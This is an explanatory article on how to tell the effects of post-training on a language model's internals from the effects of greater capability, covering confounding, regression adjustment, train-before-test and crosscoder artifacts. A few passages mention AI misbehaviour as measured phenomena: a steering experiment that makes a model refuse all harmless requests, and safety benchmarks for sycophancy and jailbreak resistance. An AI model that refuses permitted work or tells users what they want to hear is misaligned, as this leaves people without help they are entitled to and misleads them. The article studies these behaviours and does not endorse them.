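# Telling the effects of training from the effects of capability inside AI models

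## Why is it hard to tell what a training method did to a model's internals?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Developers usually start by pretraining the network on trillions of words, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Interpretability researchers, who study the numbers inside such networks, often report that post-trained models have a feature that base models lack. That is a causal claim about training. But post-trained models are usually also better at most tasks, and the feature may come with being more capable, however the model was trained.

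In a recent example, *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) collected answers to 20 prompts from five chat models and ran them all through one of the five, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta. At every word they recorded the entropy of the model's prediction, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one continuation. Entropy was clearly lowest on Llama's own answers, but the base version of the same model showed no such gap on the same texts. Part of the effect depends on numbers inside the network that track how surprising the latest word was. When Asvin G. and Lindsey pushed those numbers toward "surprising", entropy rose.

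This comparison is about as well controlled as such comparisons get, because the two Llamas have the same size and the same pretraining. They still differ in data, compute and benchmark score, and the gap in score between a base model and its post-trained version can be very large. On *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, human graders gave DeepSeek V3 Base 2.7% and the post-trained V3 40.5%, though some of that gap may come from the different prompts and output limits the two models received. Models from different families also differ in size and age. Size matters for the Llama result in particular, because the effect is essentially absent in post-trained models with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of a network) and largest in those with about 70 billion.

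### Activations, directions and probes

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each of its several dozen layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token position. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes how the activations at one position can draw on those at all earlier positions but not later ones, and how the answer comes from the final layer's activations at the last position. "Model internals" covers both the activations, which change with every input, and the weights, which are fixed once training ends.

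In Llama-3.1-8B each of these lists has 4,096 entries, so it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's state, that someone can read off from that point. Often it corresponds to a direction in the space. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found a direction for truth by subtraction. They gave the model true statements and false ones, such as sentences placing a city in a country, and took the activations at the last token:

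truth direction = average activation on true statements − average activation on false statements

A probe is a small classifier that works on activations. This one multiplies a new activation by the truth direction and converts the result into a probability that the statement is true. Du and colleagues built such a probe from the base model and applied it to the post-trained model's activations, and it classified the city statements with 95.9% accuracy. The post-trained model's own probe reached 94.7%, so post-training changed very little about how the model represents truth.

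The results for refusal were different. Du and colleagues used the same subtraction on harmful and harmless requests to get a refusal direction for each model. When they added the post-trained model's own direction to its activations, it refused all 100 harmless requests. When they added the base model's direction instead, it refused 8%. This difference may be a real effect of post-training, but the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests to begin with, compared with 98% for the post-trained model. The comparison is therefore also between a model that handles requests well and one that handles them badly.

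A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. In six families of open models, Laubrock found that probes separated human-written from AI-written German texts well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts the wrong way round.

Researchers compare directions from two models using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies it to a probe direction in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model at successive stages of training. The similarity is at least 0.998 between any two post-trained stages, but 0.72 between the base model and the post-trained stages. That is a clear difference, but hardly the difference between having a feature and lacking it. Many claims that one model has a feature and another lacks it turn out, on inspection,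 to describe differences of degree.

Asvin G. and Lindsey compared how the base and post-trained Llama represent surprise and entropy. The representations were very different, with cosine similarity near zero in all 80 layers, but the base model was processing web text and the post-trained model was processing its own chat answers. To test the effect of the text, they kept the post-trained model and the chat format fixed and changed only which model had written the assistant's side of the conversation. The two sets of activations were still nearly perpendicular. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the text, and the original comparison gives no good reason to attribute it to post-training.

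Other measures skip individual features and score how similar two models' activations are overall on the same inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall pattern of which inputs resemble which. Nearest-neighbour scores are narrower and measure how far the two models agree on which other inputs are closest to each input. Crosscoders, which learn one shared dictionary of features for two models, fall somewhere between comparing individual features and comparing whole activations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that unrelated models do not score zero on these measures. With *k* neighbours and *n* inputs, the chance overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1), so ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs give 1%. For CKA, the chance level grows with the width of the network, which is the number of values in each activation vector.

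Larger models are usually both wider and more capable. Earlier work reported that text and image networks become more similar as they scale up. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of inputs to measure how much similarity arises by chance, then corrected for it. After the correction, the increase in similarity largely disappeared from CKA-type measures, but agreement about which inputs are near neighbours remained.

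### The stages of training

Most developers publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training for a 7-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter model, and provides the data and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

In pretraining, the first stage, the Olmo networks learned to predict the next token using only text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. Other developers also include images, typically using a separate component to convert each picture into lists of numbers that the network processes alongside the text. Olmo then has two shorter stages, the first on 100 billion tokens of selected material, heavy on mathematics and code, and the second on long documents.

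The selected material deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning like those used in post-training. With the total amount of data held constant, the mix that included them averaged 50.7 on the base-model benchmarks, compared with 48.8 for the mix without them. A "base model" may therefore already have had a fair amount of assistant-like training, which makes it a less pure baseline than its name suggests.

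Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to imitate example dialogues. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model was trained on about 2.25 million dialogues at this stage. Preference training comes next and uses judgments about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict people's judgments, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Olmo uses, drops the second model and adjusts the language model's weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

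Constitutional training replaces many human judgments with a written set of principles. In the version Anthropic published in 2022, the model uses the principles to criticize and revise its own answers, then trains on the revisions. A model then uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and those choices serve as preference labels. Constitutional training therefore overlaps with both SFT and preference training, so anyone comparing "constitutional" with "ordinary" models has to specify which part of the training differs.

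The last stage is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics or coding problem, and correct attempts earn a reward.

Each training stage starts from the weights the previous one left, and capability changes between stages. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model scored 66.2% after SFT, 70.7% after DPO and 72.5% after reinforcement learning. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised the score to 78.1%. But on PopQA, a test of factual recall, the score rose from 33.1% to 37.0% with DPO and then fell to 31.9%. Because scores on different tests can move in different directions, measuring general capability requires some way of combining them. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites findings that a few underlying factors capture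 most of the variation across benchmarks.

### Confounders, mediators and six imaginary models

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) treats questions about training as problems of causal inference. The ideal experiment uses one complete recipe to train models with and without the method in question, then takes the difference between their average outcomes. This costs too much for large models, so researchers compare existing models, whose training was not assigned at random.

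A confounder is a factor that affects both which training a model received and what researchers measure inside it. It can produce a difference even where training had no effect. König and colleagues give calendar time as an example. Newer model families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures might be the reason, but over the same years training data also came to resemble the benchmark tasks more closely. Researchers can't tell from a comparison's data alone whether it is confounded. They need an experiment or outside knowledge of how the models were developed.

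Training can also be a confounder when capability is the subject of study. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) examines a reported trend in which more capable language models have activations more like those of vision models. The trend broke down for recent models, and post-training was an obvious possible cause. The paper added 25 base models and 20 post-trained ones and analyzed the two groups separately. The trend did not hold in either group, so post-training does not explain the breakdown.

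A mediator is a factor through which training has an effect. If post-training makes a model more capable, and greater capability leads to feature F, then capability is a mediator. The total effect of training is all the change it produces, including any that comes through the mediator. The direct effect is the change training would still produce if the mediator were held fixed.

Six imaginary models show how easily the two roles get mixed up.

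| Model | Training | Capability | Feature score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Base | 40 | 20 |
| B | Base | 50 | 25 |
| C | Base | 60 | 30 |
| D | Post-trained | 60 | 30 |
| E | Post-trained | 70 | 35 |
| F | Post-trained | 80 | 40 |

The base models average 25 on the feature and the post-trained models average 35, a raw gap of 10. At capability 60, where the groups overlap, models C and D both score 30, so the gap is zero.

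Suppose the developers of D, E and F started with stronger base models, which had capability 60, 70 and 80 before any post-training. If the feature follows capability as it does in A, B and C, the base models' feature scores were already 30, 35 and 40, so post-training did not change the feature. Capability is a confounder here, and comparing models at capability 60 gives the right answer.

Now suppose that D, E and F *are* A, B and C after post-training. Training raised the capability of each by 20 points, and every point of capability brings half a point of the feature:

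feature score = 0.5 × capability + direct effect of training

total effect = direct effect + 0.5 × 20 = 0 + 10 = 10

Training raised the feature by 10, entirely by making the model more capable. Comparing only C with D subtracts that whole increase, so it would be a mistake to conclude from this comparison that training had no effect.

We can't tell from the table which explanation is true, but we can from the models' history, where it is public. For checkpoints of a single model like Olmo, capability gained between stages is a mediator. For models from different companies, capability could easily be both a mediator and a confounder, since one company may start from a better base model and then improve it more.

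Matching can also mislead in the second story. C is the strongest base model, probably the largest, and D is the weakest base model after post-training. If a feature depended only on size, post-training would leave it at 20, 25 and 30 in the three models. Matching at capability 60 would then compare C, which scores 30, with D, which scores 20, and the training method would appear to have lowered the feature by 10 even though it did not change it.

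Which effect matters depends on the question. A developer who wants to know whether the next assistant will have feature F needs the total effect. If a researcher thinks preference training leaves a signature that no other route to the same ability would leave, they are talking about the direct effect. Researchers need to specify which effect they mean, and in quite a few published claims they don't.

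### Four designs and four verdicts

Researchers have four main ways to separate the effects of training from the effects of capability. A matched-capability pair is two models, like C and D, that were trained differently but perform equally well on a stated measure. A weakest-reference comparison sets the weakest model that received a method against stronger models that did not, so that any advantage from capability counts against the claimed effect of the method. A scaling sweep repeats one comparison across several model sizes or amounts of training. A seed control repeats one recipe with different random seeds to measure how much models differ by chance.

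Chance needs its own control because a training recipe does not completely determine the model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a single model by its architecture, starting parameters and training data, and the starting parameters are random. Controlling for chance can take many models. One comparison in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses sixteen. It starts with two base models and two partial reruns, each combining the starting parameters of one base model with the data order of the other, and post-trains each of the four with four different seeds.

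Once someone has applied a control, a claim gets one of these verdicts:

- Survived: the effect stays.
- Shrank: a smaller effect remains.
- Failed: the effect vanishes or reverses.
- Untested: nobody has applied a control that bears on the claim.

The same data can lead to different verdicts on direct and total effects. In the six-model example, the claim of a direct effect failed, but the claim of a total effect is untested until someone finds out where D, E and F came from. The two Llama models share one pretraining run, which is decent evidence for a total effect of post-training. A direct effect is untested because Asvin G. and Lindsey's comparison includes no base model as capable as the post-trained one.

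## Can capability be measured and subtracted?

To isolate the direct effect of a training method, researchers need to compare equally capable models trained with and without it, but such pairs often don't exist. The statistical alternative is to measure the capability of many models, estimate how much of the variation in a feature is associated with capability, and subtract that part.

### One score from many benchmarks

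Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, built a capability score for 26 chat models and 27 base models. They suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability, so that a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. They calculated the score as follows:

1. Put every model's results on twelve capability benchmarks, from grade-school mathematics to medical exam questions, into a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
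2. Rescale each column to mean 0 and variance 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not dominate.
3. Run a principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. The weights make up the first principal component.
4. Compute that weighted sum for each model. This is its capability score.

The single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table among chat models and 78.3% among base models. For example, Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, and a Qwen chat model with less than 1% as many parameters scored −7.56.

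Ren and colleagues then ranked the chat models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer. They measured how well the capability ranking agreed with each safety ranking using Spearman correlation, which runs from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgment | 82.2% |
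| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to bypass refusal | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

With correlations of 82%, ETHICS and TruthfulQA were about as closely tied to capability as ordinary capability tests. If one component explains 70.8% of the variation in twelve capability benchmarks, a typical one of the twelve correlates with it at about 84%, the square root of 0.708.

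These correlations describe the chat models of early 2024 and are now dated. They also don't rule out an effect of training. TruthfulQA scores rose with capability in both base and chat models, but more steeply in chat models (a slope of 38.2, compared with 30.8 for base models). However, the two groups' capability scores come from separate analyses and may not be on quite the same scale.

Sometimes a better measure makes the subtraction unnecessary. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, tracked accuracy almost perfectly, with a correlation of 95.5%, because it is the sum of two parts:

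Brier score = average of (accuracy at a given confidence − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first part concerns calibration. The second shrinks as a model approaches perfect accuracy. When Ren and colleagues used the square root of the first part alone, the correlation fell to 20.1%. On this measure, calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, and capability explains this difference poorly.

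### Adjusting by regression

Most features don't split so neatly, and then the usual tool is a regression across models:

feature score = a + b × capability + c × method

Here "method" is 1 for models trained with the method and 0 for the others. The coefficient *b* is the change in the feature per point of capability, and *c* is the average difference between models with and without the method at equal capability. In the six-model example, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0. The equation assumes that *b* is the same in both groups, but the TruthfulQA slopes give some reason to doubt this.

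A related approach is to predict each model's feature score from capability alone and study the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. This is riskier when the models trained with the method are also more capable, because the predicted scores then include part of the method's effect.

In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) used residuals to test whether working out what a user wants is a separate skill from doing it. Fourteen models talked to a simulated user who began with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy". Each model's alignment rank was based on how it ranked 15 candidate tasks when it stopped asking questions and started working. The score was 1 if the right task came first and 0 if it came last.

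On GDPval, a set of professional work tasks, capability at the fully specified tasks explained 43% of the variance in alignment rank between models. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it explained 50%. A component independent of capability explained 39% on both, although on GDPval it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

Noise alone would also leave a remainder after capability is subtracted, but it would not rank the same models highly on every task set. Dai and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings on three task sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.62 before they removed capability and 0.58 afterwards, and it stayed between 0.49 and 0.64 whichever model family they left out.

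The third task set, online shopping, was meant to hold capability fixed. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% when they knew what to look for, while their alignment ranks ranged from 0.28 to 0.81. But a test that every model passes can't measure the remaining differences in capability, so we can't use it to subtract them. The order of the models is better evidence that the differences in alignment aren't only due to capability. Given a vague request, Qwen3.5 35B identified the right product 54% of the time, the far larger 397B version 24%, and GPT-5.4 13%. On every task set, GPT-5.4 usually stopped asking after one or two turns, which looks much more like a habit than a lack of ability.

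The analysis has no term for a training method, so it can't show whether training instils such habits. Dai and colleagues did train the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on shopping conversations, and reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 15.2% to 23.6%.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Benchmark scores also reflect practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models with a regression of the form above, using training compute in place of capability:

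accuracy = chance level + α × (log of compute, above a threshold) + θ × newer

"Newer" is 1 for models trained after November 2023, so θ corresponds to *c*. At equal compute, newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems. After that, θ was close to zero and no longer significant.

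To test whether benchmark-like material in pretraining could explain the original gap, the researchers fine-tuned a set of older models on the practice material and compared them with the same models before fine-tuning. This produced a gap about as large as the original, and giving both groups further practice closed the new gap.

Train-before-test gives every model the same task training before comparing them. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models. Average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means identical. The first principal component's share of the variation rose from 70% to 86%. A capability score built from raw results, as in *Safetywashing*, therefore mixes general capability with practice at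 the benchmark tasks. Post-training is a major source of such practice, so the error is likely to be larger for the models whose training is in question.

Language-model loss doesn't solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues found that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was a good guide to how base models ranked after fine-tuning (an agreement of 0.78), but a weaker one for instruction-tuned models (0.51). Matching a base model to a post-trained one on loss therefore relies on a measure that works well only for the base model.

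Train-before-test needs suitable training data, and the choice of data affects the result. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports that one small model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by over 16% depending on which dataset supplied its 1,000 practice examples. Wang and Heckel replace the dataset with reinforcement learning in two stages. First, the model practises on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it the format. Then it attempts each benchmark question many times without seeing the answer, and earns a reward when an attempt matches its majority answer. Changing the initial problem moved the result by less than 1%.

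They used this method on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published scores, the fine-tuned versions were 27 points ahead on average. After equal preparation, the gap nearly disappeared, although models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept an advantage.

Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported gain came from familiarity with the task, but their result also fits another explanation. Many of the fine-tuned versions got their gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the preparation gives the base model some of the same training. If that training really improves reasoning, it would close the gap just as well. Scores on a held-out half of the benchmark were nearly the same, which rules out simple memorization but doesn't show which explanation is right.

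Gaming is another reason to equalize preparation. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 paper on competition between developers, proves that under mild conditions this kind of evaluation has a single equilibrium, in which the ranking follows the models' underlying quality.

This procedure is awkward for research on internals because fine-tuning changes the weights and possibly the feature being studied. A sensible compromise would be to measure capability in fine-tuned copies and the feature in the original models.

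### What an imperfect score does to the result

Suppose a feature depends only on capability, at half a point per point, and the post-trained models are 20 points more capable on average. The raw gap in the feature is 10 and the true *c* is 0. Now let a fifth of the variation in measured capability within each group be random noise. Noise flattens the fitted slope in proportion, from 0.5 to 0.4, and the regression subtracts too little:

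c = 10 − 0.4 × 20 = 2

After adjustment, the training method still seems to have an effect of its own, a fifth the size of the raw gap. Adding more models won't remove this apparent effect, because it comes from error in the capability measure. So when adjustment shrinks an effect without eliminating it, the remaining effect may not be real.

Combining benchmarks greatly reduces this kind of error. The capability benchmarks in *Safetywashing* had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. If each benchmark score reflects one shared capability plus independent noise, noise makes up about a third of the variation in a single benchmark and about 4% of the variation in an average of twelve.

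Practice effects don't average out in this way, and they can push the result in the opposite direction. Suppose 10 of the 20 points come from benchmark practice that doesn't affect the feature. The feature gap is then 5, but the regression still subtracts 0.5 × 20 = 10, so *c* comes out at −5 and the method appears to suppress a feature it has no direct effect on.

### Comparing dozens of existing models

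*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compares 77 open models on how closely their concepts resemble those of people. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 everyday objects, choosing which of two objects was more similar to a third. The researchers used each model's answers to build a map that places similar objects close together, then calculated how much of a human map it explained. The human map is based on 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people.

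According to the paper's abstract, the most human-like models are instruction-tuned (post-trained on instructions and responses) and have larger attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. However, attention-head dimension correlated only modestly with human-likeness (0.30) and was not a significant predictor once the paper's regression included the other attributes. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.13 and a standard error of 0.024.

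Other attributes changed sign. Studdiford and colleagues found that models with more attention heads were more human-like when that attribute was considered alone, but less so after adjustment. Training on images made no difference alone and had a negative coefficient after adjustment, though this result was at the edge of significance and based on few models. Such reversals are common when attributes occur together. Bigger models tend to have more heads, more layers, wider layers and more training data, and the study estimated sixteen coefficients from 77 models. The claim about attention-head dimension failed. The coefficient for instruction tuning is more trustworthy because many of these models come in both base and instruction-tuned versions, which separates the effect of tuning from the effects of size and architecture.

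The maps come from the models' answers, so they are only indirect evidence about internals. Ciernik and colleagues (2025) compared activations instead, in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. They used CKA to score how similar each pair of 64 vision models was on each of 23 image datasets, then checked whether the pairs that were most similar on one dataset were also the most similar on another. The average correlation was 0.756.

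This consistency depended mainly on the training objective. It was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. It was lowest between supervised models, which learn to assign images to categories, and image-text models, which learn to match images to captions. Architecture seemed to matter little, and model size seemed to matter less than the objective.

But the training objective is closely tied to the training data, as Ciernik and colleagues point out. None of the 14 image-text models were trained on either the smaller or the larger version of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled pictures. Only image-text models used the largest datasets, and all nine models trained on the larger ImageNet were supervised. So for image-text and supervised models, the study can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. The comparison between self-supervised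 and supervised models is more reliable, because both kinds are well represented among the 37 models trained on the smaller ImageNet.

Ciernik and colleagues measured each model's accuracy and related it to similarity, but they did not adjust the consistency result for accuracy. They therefore did not test whether training objectives affect consistency independently of capability.

### Overlap, families and mediators

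Groups can also fail to overlap in capability itself. If every post-trained model scores above every base model, there are no equally capable models to compare, so *c* depends on extending the base models' line beyond the most capable base model observed. A straight line is a risky guess there, especially for effects that appear mainly in large models, such as the entropy effect in Llama.

The number of models also overstates the amount of evidence. Of the 61 models in the train-before-test study, 26 are versions of Qwen, and they share much of their data, architecture and training recipe. Suppose a study has 60 models in six families of ten, the training method differs only between families, and the unexplained parts of two scores from one family correlate at 0.5. The effective number of models is then

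60 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 11

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues allow for this by treating each family as a group when they calculate standard errors. Studdiford and colleagues give each family its own baseline, and Dai and colleagues repeat their analysis with one family left out at a time. These precautions make the uncertainty estimates more realistic, but they don't increase the number of independent families.

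Even with a perfect capability score, ample overlap and independent models, adjusting for capability gives the wrong total effect when capability is a mediator. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately adjust for a mediator. They treat practice on the test task as a link between a model's release date and its accuracy, and equalize that practice to see whether release date has any other effect. Researchers who adjust for the benchmark scores of finished models make the same kind of subtraction, often unintentionally.

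To estimate the total effect, the regression should control for capability measured before the method is applied, such as the score of the base model each post-trained model started from. The regression on 77 models comes close to this, because it controls for model size and the amount of pretraining data, which are fixed before instruction tuning begins, and leaves out benchmark scores. Its result for instruction tuning is therefore best read as a total effect on human-likeness, and that claim held up.

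The direct effect of instruction tuning on human-likeness, separate from capability, is untested. Human-likeness correlated at 0.74 with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, so much of the advantage of instruction-tuned models could come from greater capability. Base models did tend to be less human-like than their BIG-Bench Hard scores would suggest, which hints at a direct effect. But the questions told each model to reply with only the name of an object, and base models are generally worse at following instructions, which may explain some of the gap.

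## Which differences come from the measuring tool or the prompt format?

Adjusting for capability doesn't help if the feature score is wrong. Much of the evidence that post-training gives models new features comes from crosscoders, and a crosscoder can label a feature as exclusive to the post-trained model when the base model has it too. Prompt format can also produce a false difference, because post-trained models usually get their input in a chat format that base models were never trained on.

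### How a crosscoder labels features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of features from a large dictionary, with only a few features active at a time. A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, does this for two models at once. It takes both models' activations on the same text and computes a single strength *f* for each feature. Each feature also has two directions, *B* for the base model and *C* for the post-trained or "chat" model, and the crosscoder uses them to reconstruct the original activations:

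base activation ≈ sum over features of (f × B) + constant

chat activation ≈ sum over features of (f × C) + constant

Since *f* is the same for both models, any difference between them has to show up in the directions. If the crosscoder doesn't need a feature to reconstruct the base model's activations, the length of *B*, written |B|, can fall to zero during training. The relative norm difference turns this into a score:

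relative norm difference = ½ × [1 + (|C| − |B|) ÷ max(|C|, |B|)]

The score is 1 if the base direction has zero length and ½ if the base and chat directions are equally long. Researchers call a feature "shared" if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9, which means that the base direction is at most a fifth as long as the chat direction.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Anthropic experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The crosscoder for the model's middle layer had 73,728 features, of which 3,176 came out as chat-only. The earlier work had suggested that such features were concepts the model learned during chat training.

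### Why most of the chat-only features were false

A crosscoder has to reconstruct activations accurately while using few features. The original version encourages this with an L1 penalty, which adds a cost for every active feature:

penalty = sum over features of f × (|B| + |C|)

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty can produce false chat-only features. One is complete shrinkage, which can happen when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Keeping a short *B* would reduce the reconstruction error slightly but increase the penalty by more, so *B* goes to zero. The concept remains in the base model's activations, in the part that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

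In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. Suppose the concept has directions of length 1 in both models and is active at strength 3. A single shared feature has a sparsity penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two separate features have a total penalty of 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1), which is also 6, and they reconstruct the activations equally well. The training objective therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, even though it is the correct description.

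The Gemma crosscoder contained 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature with nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active on different texts. Those pairs may reflect a real change in when the model uses an existing concept.

To find the false features, Minder and colleagues used a test called latent scaling. It takes a feature's chat direction and finds the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations:

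β(base) = the value of β that minimizes the sum over texts of |β × f × C − base activation|²

They computed β(chat) in the same way from the chat model's activations, then took the ratio:

ν = β(base) ÷ β(chat)

β roughly measures how strong the concept is in a model and how often it is present when the feature is active. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Calculating ν separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and its reconstruction error shows which artifact is responsible. Decoupled concepts appear in the reconstruction, and shrunken ones appear in the error.

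Of the 3,176 chat-only features, 2,132 (67.1%) had a ratio above 0.6 and counted as false. At most 1,044 passed, and only 13 had both ratios below 0.2.

Minder and colleagues then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features, a fixed average of 100 per input, and sets the rest to zero. Splitting a concept now uses two of the 100 places instead of one, and a short *B* incurs no penalty. Only 134 features came out as chat-only, and just one of them was false. BatchTopK was not simply stricter, since 301 of its 3,176 features with the highest relative norm difference had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 version.

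The same thing happened in other pairs of models:

| Fine-tuned model | L1: labelled exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

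The last two rows compare models that had already been through post-training with versions that received more of it. For the Qwen model, which got a long extra period of reinforcement learning on reasoning, 58 of the 59 apparently new features were false and BatchTopK found no new features, so the claim that this training added features failed. The estimate of how many new features chat training gave Gemma fell from thousands to between 133 and 301, depending on the criterion.

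The features that remain seem to matter for behaviour. Some respond to false statements by the user, others to personal questions about the model or to particular kinds of harmful request. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's. Of the 3,176 top-ranked BatchTopK features, the half with the highest relative norm difference closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's output on the first nine tokens of an answer, and the other half closed 6%. Ranking features by relative norm difference did not work for the L1 crosscoder.

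Even a correct list of features can leave out much of the difference between two models. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) report in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that, over full answers, the crosscoder's whole reconstruction closes about 60% of the gap between the base and chat models, and the part it fails to reconstruct also closes about 60%. A sparse autoencoder trained directly on the differences between the two models' activations closes 88%.

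A feature can also pass latent scaling without being new, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from an added one. It recommends treating a feature's apparent exclusivity as a hypothesis. Latent scaling also doesn't adjust for capability, so whether chat training directly affects these features is untested.

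### Comparing a model with itself

One way to check a tool for finding differences is to use it where there are none. Fujisawa and Kondo did this in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, which studies Qwen3-4B and a version fine-tuned on mathematics with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. They trained 12 crosscoders on two identical copies of the base model's activations, and none found any variant-specific features.

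They then compared the same model with itself, using different texts for each side. This produced 50 to 200 times as many variant-specific features as the real comparison between the base and fine-tuned models, and those features recurred across random seeds about as reliably. Differences in text can therefore look like differences between models, as they did in Asvin G. and Lindsey's comparison of web text with chat answers. Checking that features recur across seeds doesn't rule this out, because an artifact of the texts will recur too.

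Far fewer features remained in the real comparison, with matched texts. To test whether these features caused the fine-tuned model's behaviour in mathematics, Fujisawa and Kondo removed them in 100 paired trials and compared the effect with that of removing random components of the same size. They detected no effect specific to the task.

The matched random control is essential because removing almost anything from a model's activations may damage its answers. The difference between the two Qwen models remained under the same-model control, but the claim that these features explain what the model gained from training failed. With 100 trials, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

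Reinforcement learning may leave more useful features in other tasks. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues report a small set of features in Qwen2.5-3B that mediate its ability to call external tools. Tool calls have a rigid format, so a few features might control them more easily than they could control mathematical reasoning.

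Measuring the base model in the same way is a simpler control, and it can be enough to overturn a claim. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, used a sparse autoencoder to map which features in an earlier layer of Qwen3-1.7B tend to be active together with which features in a later one. After reinforcement learning, a small number of the later features accounted for a very large share of the connections. Someone who looked only at that model could mistake this for a signature of reinforcement learning, but in the base model the top 1% of features already had 42.7% of the total connection weight, and they were nearly all the same features.

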